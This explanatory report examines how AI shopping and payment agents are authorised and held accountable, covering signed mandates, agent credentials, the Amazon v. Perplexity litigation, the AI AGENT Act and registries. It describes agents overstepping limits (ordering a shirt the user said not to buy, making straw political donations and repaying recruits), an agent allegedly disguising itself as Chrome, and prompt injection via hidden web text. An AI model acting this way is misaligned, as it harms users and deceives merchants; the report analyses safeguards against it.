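Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, turns a user's instruction into a digitally signed record, called a mandate, that other companies can check. The user's phone signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

In Google's original design, a purchase with the user present has four steps:

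1. The user asks an AI agent for headphones under $150, and the agent passes the request to a shop.
2. The shop draws up a cart with the exact headphones, price and delivery terms, and signs it. The shop is then committed to that offer.
3. The user looks at the cart and signs it on their own device, usually after a fingerprint or face check. This creates a cart mandate.
4. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

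A user who will be absent at checkout signs an intent mandate, because there is no cart to sign yet. The mandate describes what they want, sets limits such as a maximum price, and has an expiry date. The agent shows it to the shop when it finds a suitable product. A shop that doubts whether the product matches what the user wants can ask them to come back and confirm.

Cart mandates and intent mandates give very different evidence in a dispute. A user who signed a cart and then says "I never ordered these" has to explain their signature on the exact item and price. A shop that sent a cheaper pair has to explain its own signature on the cart. An intent mandate proves only that the user approved a description. As Wagman points out, it cannot show that the software read the description correctly or "was free of outside incentives".

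An intent mandate is therefore only as useful as the terms that a computer can check against the purchase. If the traveller's mandate gave the dates as 12 to 14 June, the airline's system could have refused to sell flights for the following weekend, but it would have had no reason to refuse if the mandate described only a family holiday by the sea for up to $5,000. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and acceptable trade-offs, in a form that merchants can check without seeing all of the user's private instructions. Keeping instructions private can also affect the price, because an airline that can read the $5,000 limit knows how much it can charge.

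A mandate can also be wrong, because the AI agent writes it by turning the user's ordinary sentences into dates and limits. If the traveller asked for "the weekend after next" and the agent filled in the wrong dates, the mandate would contain those dates and the traveller's signature. Under American Express's promised protection, the booking would then count as correct. The traveller's best evidence would be the original sentence, if the provider had kept it.

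### Connecting the records

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

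This can happen because permissions often last longer than tasks. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application an access token instead of a password. Several weeks ago, the user may have approved a token that allows checkout. The shop accepts the token because it is still valid, and the shop doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which stays in the provider's system.

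Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the single task. The record would set limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as searching for no more than 15 minutes, buying nothing and not passing purchasing power to another agent. Each company would check the limits before acting and keep records that show any later tampering. The shop's system would then have refused the shirt order.

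*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the AI agent, and a third, signed with the user's authority, gives the agent specified powers for a limited time. A shop can verify all three, and the user can cancel the third without changing a password.

Such limits would also help against prompt injection if the bank or card network enforced them, because hidden text on a web page might mislead the AI agent but not the bank.

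### Credentials for the AI agent

A mandate records what a user wants, whereas an agent credential helps a shop tell an approved AI agent from an impostor. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a key that Visa has on file. The shop looks up the key to confirm that an approved agent sent the request, and learns whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop can also check that the request is recent and meant for that shop, which stops a thief from reusing a copied request later or at another shop. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers AI agents before they can pay and issues them payment tokens.

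An identity credential helps a shop admit shopping software while blocking bots that test stolen cards. It doesn't show whether a purchase is sensible, so an approved AI agent with a valid credential can still order 25 pairs of shoes.

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader system in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Their identifiers would attach to an instance, such as one run of the software for one user, because thousands of copies of the same AI agent can be working for different people at once. An identifier could lead to further information, such as past incidents involving the system. Chan and colleagues expected demand to come from the people and companies that deal with AI systems, who could insist on identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, adds methods for binding an AI agent to a legal person and for reversing its actions. Reversal would work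 for the shirt, because the shop could cancel the order before posting it, but it would work for the flights only if the airline had agreed in advance.

Blycha and colleagues doubt that technical identification is enough. They think current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. If an office junior connects an AI agent to the firm's bank account without the firm's approval, every signature could be valid and the firm could still dispute a payment the agent made.

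### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case about an unidentified shopping agent is Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's browser. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Software such as a browser can identify itself by sending a line of text called a "user-agent string".

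According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the software. Amazon sued in November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleged Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser.

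The trial judge's order against Comet never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and set it aside in August. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

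None of these rulings gives an AI agent a right to hide what it is. Once the court found that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, the alleged disguise no longer mattered to the hacking claims. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

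Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on how Comet worked.

Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, complaining that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that an unauthorised AI agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

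The notice puts the duty on the customer, so at present the person most clearly bound to keep an unidentified AI agent out of the store is a shopper who may not know how the software identifies itself. Amazon first suspended the accounts of some customers who used Comet, then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

The case is weaker evidence for identity rules than it may appear. Amazon always knew whose purchases these were, because Comet worked inside the customers' own accounts, with their addresses and cards. Amazon did not know that software was doing the shopping, and it wanted to know partly so that it could refuse the software access. Requiring software to identify itself as software is different from requiring it to reveal the person behind it.

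The dispute also shows why such a rule is hard to sustain by contract alone. A provider that identifies its AI agent risks having it blocked, while one whose software looks like Chrome may get through. A user-agent string is only text, so any program can copy it. Signed credentials solve that problem, but providers that identify their agents would still risk being blocked unless shops had to admit them.

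### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would combine the two duties. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July 2026 after publishing a draft in June. Large platforms would have to admit AI agents that users had authorised, on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, companies that supply the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

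Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that these AI agents would enter through a separate interface, where the platform could apply security requirements and withdraw access. The bill does not address software that, like Comet, controls the user's own browser.

The U.S. Senate's June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would cover platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Anyone who operates or offers such an AI agent would have to register, including a person who runs one only for themselves. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it or an approved certifier would then review the registration within 180 days.

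A registered AI agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid benefiting at the user's expense, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not pass its authority to another company's AI agent without the user's express permission. Neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive these duties.

Platforms could turn away AI agents whose providers had not registered, and the FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. It could also seek the penalties for breaking an FTC rule, counting each affected user as a separate violation. In 2025 the maximum was more than $50,000 per violation, so an error that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost a provider more than $50 million.

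Booking the wrong weekend would breach the bill's duty to follow the traveller's directions, so the bill is more useful to the traveller than any credential. But the June draft puts the duties on the AI agent, which cannot pay. It requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and treats an agent's violations as the provider's when they form "a pattern or practice". One bad booking by a generally careful provider might therefore bring no penalty. The FTC can ask a court for refunds when a company breaks one of its rules, but only in cases it chooses to bring.

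Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not decide when an AI agent can legally bind its user or how losses are divided among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The bill would not help much with political donations either. Few campaigns or donation platforms, if any, are likely to have 50 million customers a month, so it probably would not cover their pages.

S. 5051 is before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* judged that the privacy and security protections the June draft depends on were not yet in place. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or write standards for verifying delegation and keeping records. NIST had already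 announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February (PYMNTS, 2026).

### Registering the software, its user or its wallet

Registering providers is the easiest option to run, since there are fewer of them than users and they have assets and offices. It works less well for software without a conventional provider. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home is both user and provider, and a regulator would learn about them only if they came forward.

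Blycha and colleagues would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. Digital legal terms attached to each system would control what it may do as it acts, and the responsible person could withdraw its authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered AI agents. This would establish who is responsible for an AI agent before anything goes wrong, provided the registry checked that person's identity and kept the entry current.

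It is hard to decide what counts as one agent in a registry, because a user can start 20 copies of an AI agent and delete them an hour later. If each copy needs its own entry, the registry fills with listings for deleted copies. If one entry covers them all, an investigator still needs records to find out which copy did what.

Other rules apply to companies that handle the money. The US GENIUS Act, enacted in July 2025, brings issuers of dollar stablecoins under anti-money-laundering law, so they will have to identify their customers and be able to freeze tokens when the law requires. It takes effect by January 2027. European Union rules already require crypto exchanges to collect information about the sender and recipient of each transfer, and to check that a customer controls their own outside wallet when more than €1,000 moves to or from it.

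These duties fall on issuers and exchanges, which face penalties if they don't comply, but not on wallets. The ownerless website seller could therefore avoid an identity check until someone tried to turn its tokens into dollars at an exchange.

A stricter rule could require a verified person behind every wallet. It might only require proof that some real person stands behind the wallet, without revealing who. That would limit how many wallets a swindler could open, but the seller's customers would have nobody to sue. Alternatively, the rule could require that the person's identity be disclosed to a court or regulator. That would help the customers, but whoever holds the list of names could link people to every payment their wallets make on a public blockchain.

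### Telling people that software is asking

Several laws already require some AI systems to disclose that they are AI. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies only if the person using the bot intends to deceive, so it may not cover a user who did not know what the software would write. It also appears not to cover ordinary charity appeals, since they don't sell anything or seek votes.

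Maine's 2025 law applies even when a business does not intend to mislead. A business may not use a chatbot to deal with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable person think the chatbot is human, unless the business gives clear notice. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice. Since August 2026, the European Union has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

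Because these laws protect people rather than websites, they would not have required Comet to identify itself to Amazon's servers. They also have only a modest effect on fundraising fraud. If the food bank's emails had said that software wrote them, some of the 400 supporters might have asked about the anonymous donor, who did not exist. But an honest appeal written by software would carry the same notice, so the notice would not help donors tell the two apart. A more useful disclosure would name the charity, its registration number and a person who could confirm the offer, since donors can check those details.

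American free speech law limits what a state can make fundraisers disclose. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past gifts had reached charity. But the Court said a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. A short statement that the sender is software is closer to a disclosure of professional status than to a report on past gifts.

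### Checks at the donation page

Campaign platforms can stop false donor names more easily than they can trace responsibility afterwards. Card networks offer services that let a merchant ask the issuing bank whether a name matches the card. If a platform used one, the dentist's AI agent would fail the check as soon as it entered a stranger's name with the dentist's card. Spouses with shared accounts and people who have changed their names would sometimes fail too, so the platform should ask the donor about a mismatch before refusing the gift.

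Some checks that work against careless thieves would not stop an AI agent. The SHIELD Act, a 2024 House bill, would have required the card's security code for online political gifts and barred prepaid cards. An AI agent whose user has given it a card already has the code or a token that replaces it. A ban on prepaid cards could also block honest donors such as Matt Hodges, who gave his $50 through a virtual card, if the platform could not tell virtual cards from prepaid ones.

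Mandates would allow a better check. A platform could require the donor to sign a record stating the candidate, the amount, whether the gift repeats and that the money is the donor's own. The AI agent could fill in the form, but only the user's device could sign it. An instruction such as "help this candidate win" would not be enough, and the dentist would have to review a specific gift before it was made. The loss of convenience seems small, because people have little need for political donations to be made without their involvement. Once it has a quorum, the FEC could encourage such a record through its donation-screening rules.

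### Keeping logs and paying losses

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would require real-time records of what an AI agent did, which the user could ask to see. In the dentist's case, prosecutors and the FEC would have to determine what the dentist saw and when, and logs are the only measure that addresses that question. They would show whether a person or the software chose the five strangers' names, and whether anyone opened the alert.

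The draft makes an exception for records that the user has told the AI agent to delete. This protects privacy, but it would also let a user who planned a straw-donor scheme erase the evidence beforehand. Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but a person who deletes everything each evening out of habit has a plausible excuse. A rule could require providers to keep records of payments and of messages asking for money, while letting users delete the rest. According to Fortune's article, the bill as introduced also would not expressly require records that connect the provider's account of events with the shop's and the payment service's.

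Insurance can cover the loss. If one AI booking in 500 caused a $2,000 loss, insuring every booking would cost about $4 each, before the insurer's expenses. A provider could add that to its fee and refund the traveller without anyone proving fault. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's later proposal on AI liability did not require it, and the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

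A bond is money or a guarantee that someone must put up before operating. Many states already require one from professional charity solicitors. A bond suits an AI agent that takes payments from strangers, though it has the same limits as the deposits described earlier. Neither a bond nor insurance corrects a false name in a campaign's public reports, and insurance that paid penalties for straw donations would weaken the purpose of those penalties.

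The table applies each measure to four failures: the wrong holiday weekend, the dentist's gifts in strangers' names, the ten recruits the dentist's AI agent repaid, and the website seller whose deployer cannot be found.

| Measure | Wrong weekend, within budget | Five strangers' names | Ten repaid recruits | Ownerless seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Catches the error only if the dates are in it | Works if the platform requires the donor's own signature | Little, since the recruits can sign for themselves | No user to sign |
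| Agent credential | No effect | Could reveal that one AI agent sent all five gifts | No effect if the recruits donate themselves | Some shops and payment firms could refuse it |
| Provider registration | Identifies a company with duties to the traveller | Donation pages probably fall outside the Senate bill | Same | Nobody to register |
| Verified wallets | No effect | Little, since the bank knows the dentist | Could help trace the repayments | Names someone, unless the identity is false or the person has died |
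| Notice that software is writing | No effect | No effect | Recruits learn who is asking, not that the plan is illegal | Warns customers before they pay |
| Donor checks | Not relevant | Strong | Weak, since names and cards match | Not relevant |
| Logs | Show what the AI agent read and did | Show who chose the names | Show the emails and what the dentist saw | Probably nobody to produce them |
| Insurance or bond | Pays the loss | Cannot correct the record | Cannot correct the record | Pays if the seller had to provide it first |

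The recruits are the hardest case for these measures because every credential is genuine. The emails and repayments reveal the scheme, but the campaign can't see either. Investigators could subpoena those records, but they would first need a reason to look. A provider could do more at the start by refusing to let its AI agent repay people for political donations.

### The costs

Swindlers do not register, so any measure that depends on registration affects them only where someone else checks for it, such as a marketplace, card network, exchange or cloud provider. These checks make fraud harder, but they can push it towards people who pay outside these services, and a swindler can also hire a registered person as a front.

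Honest users would do most of the paperwork. Under the June draft, a hobbyist who wrote a small program to reorder printer ink from a large platform would have to register with a federal agency. US drone rules exempt people who fly only for fun from registering a drone of 250 grams or less. A similar exemption could cover people who run an AI agent for themselves and spend less than, say, $500 a month. Sellers who take money from strangers would still have to register, since an unidentified person can do the most damage in that role.

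Records of what AI agents do also show what their users want. A complete log of one person's agent could show the medicines they compared, the clinic they looked up and the candidates they considered supporting. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which warns that liability for such tools would discourage journalism and research. Reporters use automated software to collect information from websites whose owners would rather not provide it.

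The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a fine on a woman who had distributed unsigned leaflets about a school tax. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it rejected California's demand that charities routinely report their major donors to the attorney general. But courts have also upheld laws requiring campaigns to name their contributors. A law requiring identification when an AI agent collects or gives money would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one requiring it whenever an AI agent posts an opinion.

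Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. FBT Gibbons says payment networks, platforms and their technical rules are becoming the de facto regulators of shopping by AI agents, ahead of courts and legislatures. Amazon has tested a "Buy for Me" feature that buys from other brands' websites, while keeping Meta's AI agent out of its own store. If a small provider could not get a credential from a card network, its product would be unable to pay by card even though it was lawful.

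Wagman also sees a risk from the approved companies themselves. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that later earns fees or advertising money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that users could not see and a valid credential would not reveal. Wagman wants enforceable rules on disclosing paid influence, similar to those for brokers and financial advisers. The Senate bill's ban on benefiting at the user's expense would serve much the same purpose.

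The June draft includes some protection against control by a few companies. Platforms would have to offer fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that turned an AI agent away on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single provider or platform owned or mostly funded. These rules would govern access to platforms, but Visa, Mastercard and American Express could still run their own approval schemes, so a provider registered with the FTC might also need the networks' permission.
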